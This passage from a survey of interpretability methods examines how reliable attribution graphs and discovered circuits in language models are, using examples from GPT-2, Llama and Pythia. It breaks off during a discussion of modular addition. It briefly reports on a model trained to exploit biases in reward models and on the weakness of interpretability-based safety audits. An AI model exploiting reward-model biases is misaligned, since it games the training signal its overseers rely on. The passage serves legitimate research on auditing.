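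"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its examples as "existence proofs" and as "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of its tools. Lindsey et al. suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond these examples but say they can't guarantee it. This wording fits the evidence, but the introduction also states that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, which is a claim about prevalence that the case studies can't support.

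The low success rate would be a problem even for a study designed to measure prevalence. Suppose a team draws 100 two-step questions at random and gets readable graphs for 25 of them, all of which show the intermediate step. The rate among the 100 questions could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, because the other 75 graphs are unreadable. If only 12 of the 25 graphs showed the step, the range would be 12% to 87%. Drawing more prompts would not narrow these ranges much unless a larger share of the graphs became readable.

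It also isn't safe to treat the readable graphs as typical. The method freezes the attention weights, so a graph doesn't show why a head attends to one word and not another. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model in French for the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to work by changing where heads attend, and their method could not trace it. They present this as a counterexample to their own approach. Mechanisms that rely on such steps will be under-represented among the readable graphs.

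Labour is less of an obstacle. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. Reading 100 graphs might therefore take a few hundred hours, which a research team could manage.

To study refusals, Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 varied harmful requests from an existing dataset, ranked the features by average influence, and found several dozen that were consistently influential when the model refused. This supports a broader claim than any single graph could, although a feature's average influence doesn't show how many refusals depend on it.

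Another count used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score AI responses during training. One feature related to these biases was active in all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as chats, but in only one of them without that formatting. This is good evidence that the feature is nearly always active in short chats with this model. The evidence that it influences what the model writes comes from only three examples with graphs.

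Ameisen and colleagues also calculate prompt-independent connection strengths between features. The raw values are often misleading, because two features that are never active together can still have a strong connection. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together in a large body of text makes many connections easier to interpret, but the weighted values depend on which texts the researchers sampled.

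### What a single case is good for

Single cases work best as counterexamples. One well-tested couplet refutes the claim that language models always choose rhymes at the last moment. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. Their graph showed that one pathway had instead estimated the rough size of the sum while another calculated its last digit. This case refutes the claim that a model's account of its own arithmetic is always accurate, but it doesn't refute the claim that such accounts are usually accurate.

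Case studies can also suggest hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues argue that as models become more complex, finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, which researchers can sometimes do with simpler tools such as probes. In the poem case, for example, the graph contradicted their initial guess. They report that many of their results surprised them, but acknowledge that they did not register predictions in advance or run a blinded comparison. These omissions matter little if the hypothesis is then tested separately.

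An incident investigation needs to explain only one event. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he did not write. Other graphs had suggested that "can't answer" features are active by default in chats and that "known answer" features suppress them when the model recognises a name. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy prompt, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Their activity is a plausible cause of this error, but claiming that false citations generally arise this way would require a sample of them.

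Incident investigators, however, can't swap their prompt for a similar one with a clearer graph. If incidents resemble the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, about three quarters of these investigations would end without a satisfying explanation.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, object that early circuit research often examined one sample at a time, which reveals little about a task as a whole. Later researchers averaged their scores over many prompts. But Wu and colleagues also found that circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small can fall into separate families, depending on the template. An average over several families might not describe any one prompt accurately, so it is still worth examining individual prompts before averaging over them.

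*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that interpretability findings are statistical and causal inferences, and that researchers should therefore report their uncertainty, state the scope of their claims and compare their results with a suitable baseline, such as the same network with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis without the proper statistical correction found regions that seemed to respond to pictures of people.

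The paper also points out that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which is a problem for claims that a mechanism exists. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that a particular graph is the only good account. For the Dallas prompt, the narrow claim that a representation of the state affects the answer is much easier to defend than every link in the diagram.

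The two sides disagree less than it seems, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work that aims to generate hypotheses. They disagree about when researchers stop exploring and start making claims. Calling a result an "existence proof" is already a claim, so it is reasonable to expect researchers to test it against rival explanations. They need to estimate frequency only once they use words such as "often" or "routinely".

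This method is a poor fit for safety audits, because an audit often has to draw a conclusion from finding nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a problem with their methods should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. Suppose the method exposes a dangerous mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. An auditor who starts with a 50% suspicion and finds nothing should lower it only to 43%. Trying more prompts would reduce it further if each prompt offered an independent chance of detection, but if a mechanism works mainly through attention, the method could miss it on every prompt.

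## Circuits found again on redrawn prompts

Most circuit studies now average over hundreds of prompts, and researchers can test such an average by redrawing the prompts and rerunning the analysis on the same model. Méloux and colleagues did this a hundred times for each of several circuits, and the edges they found often differed between draws.

### How much an edge's effect varies between prompts

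The starting point is the score of one edge on one pair of prompts. Méloux and colleagues define it as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

where x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted prompt and M(x) is the activation that edge e carries when the model reads x. Y is the value of the metric when the model reads x but edge e carries the stated activation. The score therefore measures the effect of noising that one edge. If noising lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.9, the score is −0.6. Chance enters only with the choice of the pair.

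A circuit study estimates the population mean of this score:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much S varies from pair to pair. Méloux and colleagues measure this variation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean.

Computing S exactly takes two forward passes per edge per pair, or about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 1,000 pairs. Exact scores were therefore computed only for this model, on IOI and a task called Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and should continue with a number above 45.

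The exact scores had a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. Edge attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, often gave coefficients above 1, so the standard deviation exceeded the mean. If an edge's scores followed a normal distribution with a coefficient of exactly 1, about one prompt in six would give it the wrong sign. The approximation also tends to produce smaller average scores than the exact method, so part of the increase in the coefficient comes from dividing by a smaller mean.

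### Why averaging helps only slowly

Suppose two edges have true means of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a coefficient of variation of 1 and independent errors. After n prompts, the difference between their averages has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √((1² + 0.9²)/n), or about 1.35/√n. The weaker edge ranks higher when this difference is negative. The last column repeats the calculation with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the typical value for exact scores.

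| Independent prompts | Chance of the wrong order, coefficient 1 | Chance of the wrong order, coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34% | 21% |
| 100 | 23% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | under 0.01% |

Halving the coefficient helps as much as quadrupling the number of prompts, so a better scoring method can help more than a bigger dataset.

Ranking two edges in the wrong order changes the circuit only when the cutoff falls between them, because then one edge replaces the other. Among thousands of edges, some will nearly always lie just above and just below the cutoff with almost the same score. If two edges have mean scores of 1.00 and 0.99, it takes about 54,000 prompts to reduce the chance of ranking them wrongly to 5%. With 1,000 prompts, the order of many edges near the cutoff is still nearly random, so a new draw of prompts will put different ones in the circuit.

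The ranking of real edges can be more or less stable than in this example. All edges are scored on the same prompts, and a prompt that makes the model respond strongly probably raises many scores at once. These shared errors partly cancel when the edges are ranked. But n has to be the effective sample size. In the earlier example, 300 prompts from 15 templates were equivalent to about 29 independent ones, so a study of that size would belong in the 30-prompt row of the table.

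### A hundred bootstrap datasets

Méloux and colleagues used the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to match a verb to a singular or plural noun. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters. One version is the base model, and the other was trained further to follow instructions.

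For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, ran the whole discovery procedure on each, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of resulting circuits. They also changed the data in two other ways, by generating new datasets and by paraphrasing the prompts. The discovery procedure was EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching by Hanna and colleagues that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each case.

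| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama base | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama base | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama base | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
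| Agreement, Llama instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. At 0.79, they share about 88%.

The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small usually consists of a single edge, so its perfect score is uninformative. Without it, the bootstrap mean drops to 0.50. The paraphrase column has no agreement results. Over the five cases that all three columns cover, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Scores also vary widely between pairs of circuits. For IOI in the base Llama model, the bootstrap index has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs are nearly identical and others have almost nothing in common.

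Most of the circuits with a listed size have fewer than 30 edges, so swapping even one edge noticeably lowers the Jaccard index. If a seven-edge circuit loses one edge and gains another, the index is 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. The figures in the table may not carry over to the much larger circuits that Hanna and colleagues look for, which have several hundred edges in GPT-2 small.

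The bootstrap column is also much lower than the column for new datasets, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ from each other about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The gap suggests that the two experiments differed in some other way, perhaps in the size or make-up of the datasets. Méloux and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than the choice of individual edges is to sampling noise.

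The error rates support the same conclusion. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. For IOI in the base Llama model, it was 66% under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. Redrawing the prompts shouldn't change the quality of the circuits that much. So the table is good evidence that circuits can change when the data change, but weak evidence about which kind of data change affects them most.

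Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. GPT-2 small does score higher than either Llama model on IOI, the one task where the table allows an informative comparison. But the models also differ in architecture and training data, so size may not be the reason.

### A stable core with a changing edge

Parts of a circuit can be stable even when the whole is not. In a separate experiment on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the discovery method's settings together and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most frequent edge, from the feed-forward block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Reporting only the most frequent edges would give a much more reproducible but less complete result.

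Makou and colleagues drew their prompts three times and compared circuits for different bands of input. The edges shared by all bands were much more stable across draws than the edges specific to one band, which appeared in only one or two of the three draws. This is partly expected, since an edge that scores far above the cutoff will pass in every band and every draw. But it means that the parts of a circuit that seem to distinguish one kind of input from another are the most likely to be accidents of the sample.

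The Jaccard index gives every edge the same weight, so it can't show this pattern. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core in circuits that look unstable.

### A scoring method with less noise

Wu and colleagues accept that EAP-IG gives different circuits on resampled data, but they trace part of the problem to how it combines its gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps. Let a(k) be one number in an edge's activation at step k, and g(k) the gradient of the metric with respect to that number. Integrated gradients, the "IG" in the name, scores the number as

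[(a(K) − a(0)) / K] × [g(0) + g(1) + … + g(K−1)]

Conductance, which Wu and colleagues use instead, scores it as

g(0)·[a(1) − a(0)] + g(1)·[a(2) − a(1)] + … + g(K−1)·[a(K) − a(K−1)]

Both formulas score an edge by summing over all the numbers in its activation. The first gives every gradient the same weight, as though the activation moved equally far in each step. But the network is nonlinear, so an activation can barely move in one step and jump in the next. The second formula weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step.

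The difference can reverse a ranking. Wu and colleagues prove this with an example in which the output is the sum of two branches and the input moves from 0 to 3. The breakdown below divides that range into three equal stretches.

| | Movement of the activation | Gradient | True effect | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 | 1, then 0, then 1 | 2/3 | 10/9 | 2/3 |
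| Branch 2 | 1, then 1, then 1 | 1/3 throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Branch 1 moves most in the middle stretch, where its movement has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients still credits it with that movement, so it ranks branch 1 above branch 2, although branch 2 contributes more. (The paper prints both integrated-gradient scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.)

Wu and colleagues call the missing property additive order preservation. Suppose a function is a sum of branches, and patching one branch changes the output more than patching another. A scoring method preserves order if it always gives the first branch the larger score in absolute value. Conductance preserves order because its score for a branch in such a sum equals the change caused by patching that branch. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole language model, because the residual stream adds up the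 outputs of earlier components but later layers process the total nonlinearly.

The researchers tested their method, CEAP, on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, the larger with 2.8 billion parameters. For each of the same three tasks, they took four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit on each, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They tested each template separately because they had found that different templates activate different circuits.

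Wu and colleagues report their results as curves, one for each template, model and range of circuit sizes, with no overall average. They describe the overlap for CEAP as higher than for EAP-IG or at least equal to it, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but the paper doesn't support a single figure for its size. A method could raise the overlap by always choosing the same edges, whatever the task. They checked for this and found that CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, though not consistently better.

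A better scoring method reduces only scoring error. The exact scores in GPT-2 small had a coefficient of variation of about 0.5, which is a property of the model. CEAP can bring a ranking closer to the one exact patching would give on the same 1,000 prompts, but another 1,000 prompts would still give a somewhat different ranking.

### Sampling noise and non-identifiability

Even an unlimited supply of prompts might not single out one circuit. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability and distinguish it from the instability they measured. Adding prompts reduces sampling noise but not non-identifiability, which arises when several different circuits meet the criteria equally well. For instance, if a model has two routes to the right answer and either is enough, a circuit with the first route and a circuit with the second can both reproduce the behaviour.

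Using more prompts also doesn't remove a gradient method's approximation error. With enough prompts, the average score from edge attribution patching settles on a fixed value, but that value can differ from the average of the exact patching effects. A study could therefore find the same wrong circuit on every redrawn set of prompts.

Redrawing the prompts can therefore count against a claim about a circuit but can't fully confirm it. If the circuits differ, the sample was too small for the claim, or the population contains more than one circuit. If they agree, the method gives a repeatable result, but another method might find a different circuit with equal support. To tell sampling noise from a mixed population or non-identifiability, researchers can increase the number of prompts and check whether the overlap between circuits approaches 1. To look for non-identifiability, they can keep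 a large dataset fixed, change the method and compare circuits that are equally faithful.

Méloux and colleagues have some evidence of the second kind. They ran seven versions of the method on the same Greater-Than data in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the seven circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, but some of them shared very few edges with the reference circuit (the lowest Jaccard index was 0.086). At first sight, these circuits look like several equally good explanations of one behaviour.

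Equal errors may not show that the circuits are equally good. On IOI in the same model, circuits of 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges all had an error of 69%. If the error hardly depends on which edges are in the circuit, it may mostly reflect the corrupted activations everywhere else. Some of the seven versions also neutralise the rest of the model in a different way, which changes the question as well as the method. Changing the corruption alone can also change the circuit, as it did in GPT-2 small when Méloux and colleagues varied the amount of random noise they added to the token vectors to make the corrupted input.

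Méloux and colleagues write that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since some of the variability may come from finite samples or approximation error.

### When the control group is a single draw

Researchers also make random draws when they build a comparison group. To show that certain heads matter, they often disable those heads and then disable an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. If the random set does as much damage, the chosen heads aren't special. Many studies draw the random set only once.

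In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) checked whether one random control set per model was enough by drawing eight more. The task was induction, in which the model sees token A followed by token B, then some filler, then A again, and should predict B. The test used 2,000 random sequences and three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates only about a billion of its seven billion parameters at a time.

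| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Original control draw | Mean of eight further draws | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, disabling the first random set of heads made the model almost nine times as accurate, the most extreme result of nine random draws. Xu ran three follow-up experiments, failed to find a cause, and attributed the jump mainly to chance in which heads were drawn. With only the first draw, a researcher might have concluded that these heads suppress induction and set out to explain how.

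Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. Stopping at one draw because its effect is small is risky. The draws for Pythia 1B ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, so a single draw could easily have landed near the baseline of 4.05% and looked like a clean control.

The main finding survives in this case. Disabling the 11 heads that Xu had selected for induction in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy to 0%, lower than disabling any of the nine random sets did. But nine random sets are too few to support a strong statistical claim. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would still have a one in ten chance of producing the lowest accuracy of the ten sets. Reducing that chance to 5% would require at least 19 random sets, all less damaging than the selected heads.

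## Circuits when the wording, the template or the vocabulary changes

Redrawing prompts from one generator leaves the sentence templates and the type of vocabulary unchanged. But a claim about how a model handles indirect objects or verb agreement also covers sentences with other templates and words. Researchers have tested several circuits on such sentences, and their results at first seem contradictory.

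### A neuron with several meanings

The problem is older than most circuit research. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They picked a neuron in the final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences followed a pattern, so the neuron seemed to stand for some concept. When they repeated the experiment on the same model with a different dataset, they saw different patterns. The same thing happened with weighted combinations of neurons.

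Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). A simple classifier could also tell from BERT's internal representations which dataset a sentence came from. The researchers attribute the variation in patterns to the geometry of those representations and to the narrow slice of possible English that any ordinary collection of text covers. If each dataset occupies its own region of the space, the sentences that activate a neuron most are the ones at the edge of that region, and what they share depends on the dataset. The researchers recommend running such experiments on several datasets.

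Circuit researchers intervene on the model, which gives stronger evidence than reading the sentences that activate a neuron. But they usually do so with prompts of a single format, so it is also unclear whether their findings hold for other prompts.

### The indirect object circuit outside its templates

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits by searching for the inputs on which each circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The circuits were for IOI, Greater-Than and completing Python docstrings. Some of the worst inputs look entirely ordinary. This search doesn't measure how common failures are, but it shows that a good average score can hide them.

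In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed prompts that should break the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a three-step procedure that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. This can't work if both names occur twice, so Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives away the drink. They called this format DoubleIO, and they called a version with a third "Mary" TripleIO. They ran 200 prompts of each type through GPT-2 small, the original circuit and, later, new circuits that they found for the two formats. The table gives average logit differences in favour of "Mary".

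| Prompt format | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit ÷ model | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The full model still scores "Mary" higher on the new formats, though by a smaller margin, and the original circuit outperforms it. A circuit is supposed to reproduce the model, so a ratio of 2.59 is as much a failure as one far below 1.

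The circuit and the full model behave differently on DoubleIO prompts because of how researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second "John", and the test replaces all their other inputs with average values. The second "Mary" in a DoubleIO prompt therefore never reaches these heads, and the circuit always suppresses "John". The full model detects both repetitions and has to select between them. The original prompts repeat only one name, so they did not reveal this difference.

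The DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. DoubleIO needs 10 extra edges and TripleIO 20 to bring in the repeated "Mary", so the edge overlap is 92% and 85%, respectively. Nainani and colleagues count edges separately for each word position in their hand-built diagram, so these counts are not comparable with the 32,491 edges of the automated methods.

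They began their search by adding paths to the original circuit, which favours a high overlap with it. They then measured the effects of the model's other heads and found none important enough to add, so the reuse is probably real. But the new circuits recover only 77% and 79% of the model's margin, so more than a fifth must come from outside them. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit also did better when "Mary" came before "John", and averaging over both orders hides this difference.

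### Circuits for one prompt at a time

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) built a separate IOI circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs one forward pass and no patching. It identifies the components that made a head attend where it did and the signal they sent, which is the small part of their output that the head responded to.

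The resulting circuits fall into distinct clusters that depend on the structure of the prompt. The same head receives different signals in different clusters, and these signals correspond to different ways of working out the right name. Franco and colleagues saw something similar when they translated the task. The model used many of the same components in different languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

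Wu and colleagues found a sharper split in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. They took 1,000 prompts from 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version, found a circuit for every prompt and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. The prompts formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The overlap within groups shows that single-prompt circuits are not simply too noisy to match.

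Two of their prompts suggest a possible reason for the split:

- "The senators like to watch television shows and". The corrupted version makes "senators" singular (and "like" becomes "likes"), so the model has to carry this information from the start of the sentence to the end.
- "The teachers the parent". This is the start of a sentence such as "The teachers the parent likes are here". The corrupted version changes only the last word, to "parents", so the information is already where the model needs it.

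Circuit discovery only finds components that respond to the corruption, so we should expect different edges if the corruption enters the network at different places. This is only a guess about what separates the two groups, but if it is right, part of the split comes from how the researchers built the prompt pairs.

Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates. Their own result makes this less certain, because their 30 templates fall into two groups, which suggests that the number of different circuits may stay small even if the number of templates is unlimited. Testing this would take many more templates, ideally written by people who didn't know the existing groups.

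They also tested whether a model with fewer connections would have to use one circuit for all templates. They used openly released models whose training had set most of the weights to zero, and a task in which the model has to close a Python string with the right type of quotation mark. Circuits for different templates had a mean Jaccard index of 0.31 to 0.34 in these sparse models and 0.37 to 0.38 in two ordinary ones, so sparsity didn't increase the overlap. All of these values are far from zero, so the near-total separation in GPT-2 small may not be typical.

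### The same task with rarer words

Makou and colleagues kept the prompt template fixed and changed only the vocabulary. In their main task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractor words and the first five words again, and should then predict the target. They sorted words by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text into four bands of 703 words each, matched for word length. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to the words' frequencies.

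They made three draws for each condition, each with freshly sampled words and 1,500 new sequences, and ran the automated method of Conmy and colleagues on each draw. Across five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

Word frequency affects which edges the method picks, but much less than drawing new words from the same band does. In the largest model, circuits from two different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from two draws within the same band. Across the five models, the gap between these averages ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 and was statistically distinguishable from zero in every model.

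Between 87% and 93% of the edges specific to one band appeared in only one of the three draws, depending on the model. Between 57% and 82% of the edges shared by all five conditions appeared in all three draws.

#### Testing whether the circuits are interchangeable

Makou and colleagues then asked whether the differences matter for what the circuits do. They started from the universal core, the edges shared by all five conditions, added further edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

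transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands ÷ gain on the circuit's own band

A transfer efficiency of 100% means that the added edges help equally on every band, and a value near 0% means that they help only on their own. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, 81%.

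They seem to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the universal core, including those it shares with two or three other conditions, although they describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. The gains equal the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit, and they also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If they did add all the edges outside the core, the test compares whole circuits, and some of the transfer is unsurprising.

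Their analysis of shared edges is easier to interpret. The universal core, meaning the edges shared by all five conditions, keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The method seems to find one of several workable routes on each run, so requiring edges to appear every time discards much of what the circuits have in common.

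The circuits are not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, while those from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the difference reversed direction in four of the five models.

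Circuits also had a small advantage when tested on their own band, of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, which is close to the smallest difference the test can reliably detect (0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model). Makou and colleagues think the advantage comes from how they neutralised the rest of the model. When they set the other activations to zero, it disappeared, but this also left the three largest models barely able to do the task. When they used average activations, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, but in those three models it was larger than before, at about 0.05 to 0.07. The data are as consistent with a small real effect of word frequency as with no effect.

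#### The positive control

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a table memorised in training. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall, and disabling the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. So before searching for circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

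They then ran their usual procedure on the six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, while circuits for different rules averaged 0.21, not much above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, compared with 81% to 97% between word-frequency bands. The control shows that the procedure can detect two entirely separate mechanisms, but not that it would detect one mechanism with a small extra part for rare words.

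### Why the studies seem to disagree

The four studies changed different things and compared circuits in different ways.

| Study | What changed | Prompts per circuit | Similarity of the circuits | Did circuits work on the other prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A name repeated in extra sentences | 200 in each format | All 26 heads shared, 85–92% of edges | The original circuit beat the full model |
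| Franco and colleagues | Prompt structure, language | 1 | Many heads shared, signals often different | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence frame | 1 | Almost no shared edges between two groups | One pair of prompts, with mixed results |
| Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | 1,050 | Jaccard index 0.37–0.76 between bands | Mostly yes |

Overlap measures whether two circuits have the same parts, while interchangeability measures whether one circuit works on the other's prompts, and neither guarantees the other. Two circuits that follow alternative routes to the same answer can share no edges and still work on each other's prompts. Two circuits with the same parts may also compute the answer differently, since Franco and colleagues found the same heads responding to different signals.

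Results also depend on the level of detail at which researchers evaluate a circuit. Many work at source level, keeping all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. A circuit with the edges A→C and B→D shares no edges with one made of A→D and B→C, but a source-level test treats them as identical because both contain the sources A and B. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the universal core had an accuracy of about 0.12 at edge level, and switching to source level raised it by 0.85. Comparing heads alone can therefore make circuits look both more alike and more complete than they are.

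Two studies of subject-verb agreement got nearly opposite results. Makou and colleagues used a single frame, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and "is" or "are". Circuits for nouns in different frequency bands had a Jaccard index of 0.54 to 0.84, about the same as circuits from two draws within one band. Wu and colleagues changed the grammar of the sentence and found almost no overlap between their two groups. They studied a different model and used single-prompt circuits, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that sentence structure matters far more than vocabulary.

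### Paraphrases and templates

Wu and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the paraphrase test by Méloux and colleagues, in which circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 when the prompts were reworded. Wu and colleagues cite that work as showing that paraphrases can change circuits dramatically, but this is hard to reconcile with averages of 0.64 to 0.89 in the individual cases. The two experiments differ in at least three ways.

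First, Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for IOI and Greater-Than but not for subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues report the near-zero overlap. Second, most of the circuits for which Méloux and colleagues give a size have fewer than 30 edges. The circuits for the senators and the teachers have more than 700 each. A very small circuit contains only the highest-scoring edges, which are the least likely to change.

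The third difference, averaging, could produce the disagreement by itself. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset rely on one set of edges and half on another set of the same size, with no edges in common. Averaging the scores over all the prompts gives a circuit that contains both sets. If paraphrasing leaves each prompt in its own half, the averaged circuit stays the same and the Jaccard index is 1. But the circuits for any two prompts from different halves have an index of 0, and the averaged circuit is twice as large as either of them.

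A transfer test, which runs one prompt's circuit on another prompt, could show whether Wu and colleagues' two groups reflect two mechanisms or two interchangeable routes. They report one such test, on the senators and teachers prompts, whose circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.126. The score is the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. On the senators prompt, the full model scored 0.35, the senators circuit 0.34 and the teachers circuit 0.26, so the teachers circuit mostly worked. On the teachers prompt, the full model scored 0.12, the teachers circuit 0.07 and the senators circuit −0.22.

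Wu and colleagues interpret the negative score as the borrowed circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. But activations outside a circuit come from the corrupted prompt, which favours the wrong verb forms by design, so a circuit that did nothing would also score below zero. The corrupted prompt's score would separate the two explanations, but they don't report it. Repeating the test on whole groups, with an averaged circuit for each group and several draws of prompts, would need little beyond the two teams' existing methods.

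## The same model trained again from another seed

Nearly all the circuits so far came from networks trained only once. Tiny networks that learn arithmetic take little compute to retrain from other seeds, and researchers can write down their whole mechanism, which makes it easier to tell whether two copies share it.

### Adding numbers on a circle

A favourite task is modular addition, in which the network reads two numbers a and b and outputs the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 12 this is arithmetic on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3. Networks that learn the task tend to place the numbers on circles, giving each number n the angle

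θ(n) = 2πkn/p

where the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and passing a full turn takes care of the remainder.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues described two ways in which small transformers use these angles. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using the school formula

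cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) sin θ(b)

and its counterpart for the sine. It then scores each candidate answer c by cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points, which takes no multiplication. Their midpoint is

cos((θ(a) − θ(b))/2) · [cos((θ(a) + θ(b))/2), sin((θ(a) + θ(b))/2)]

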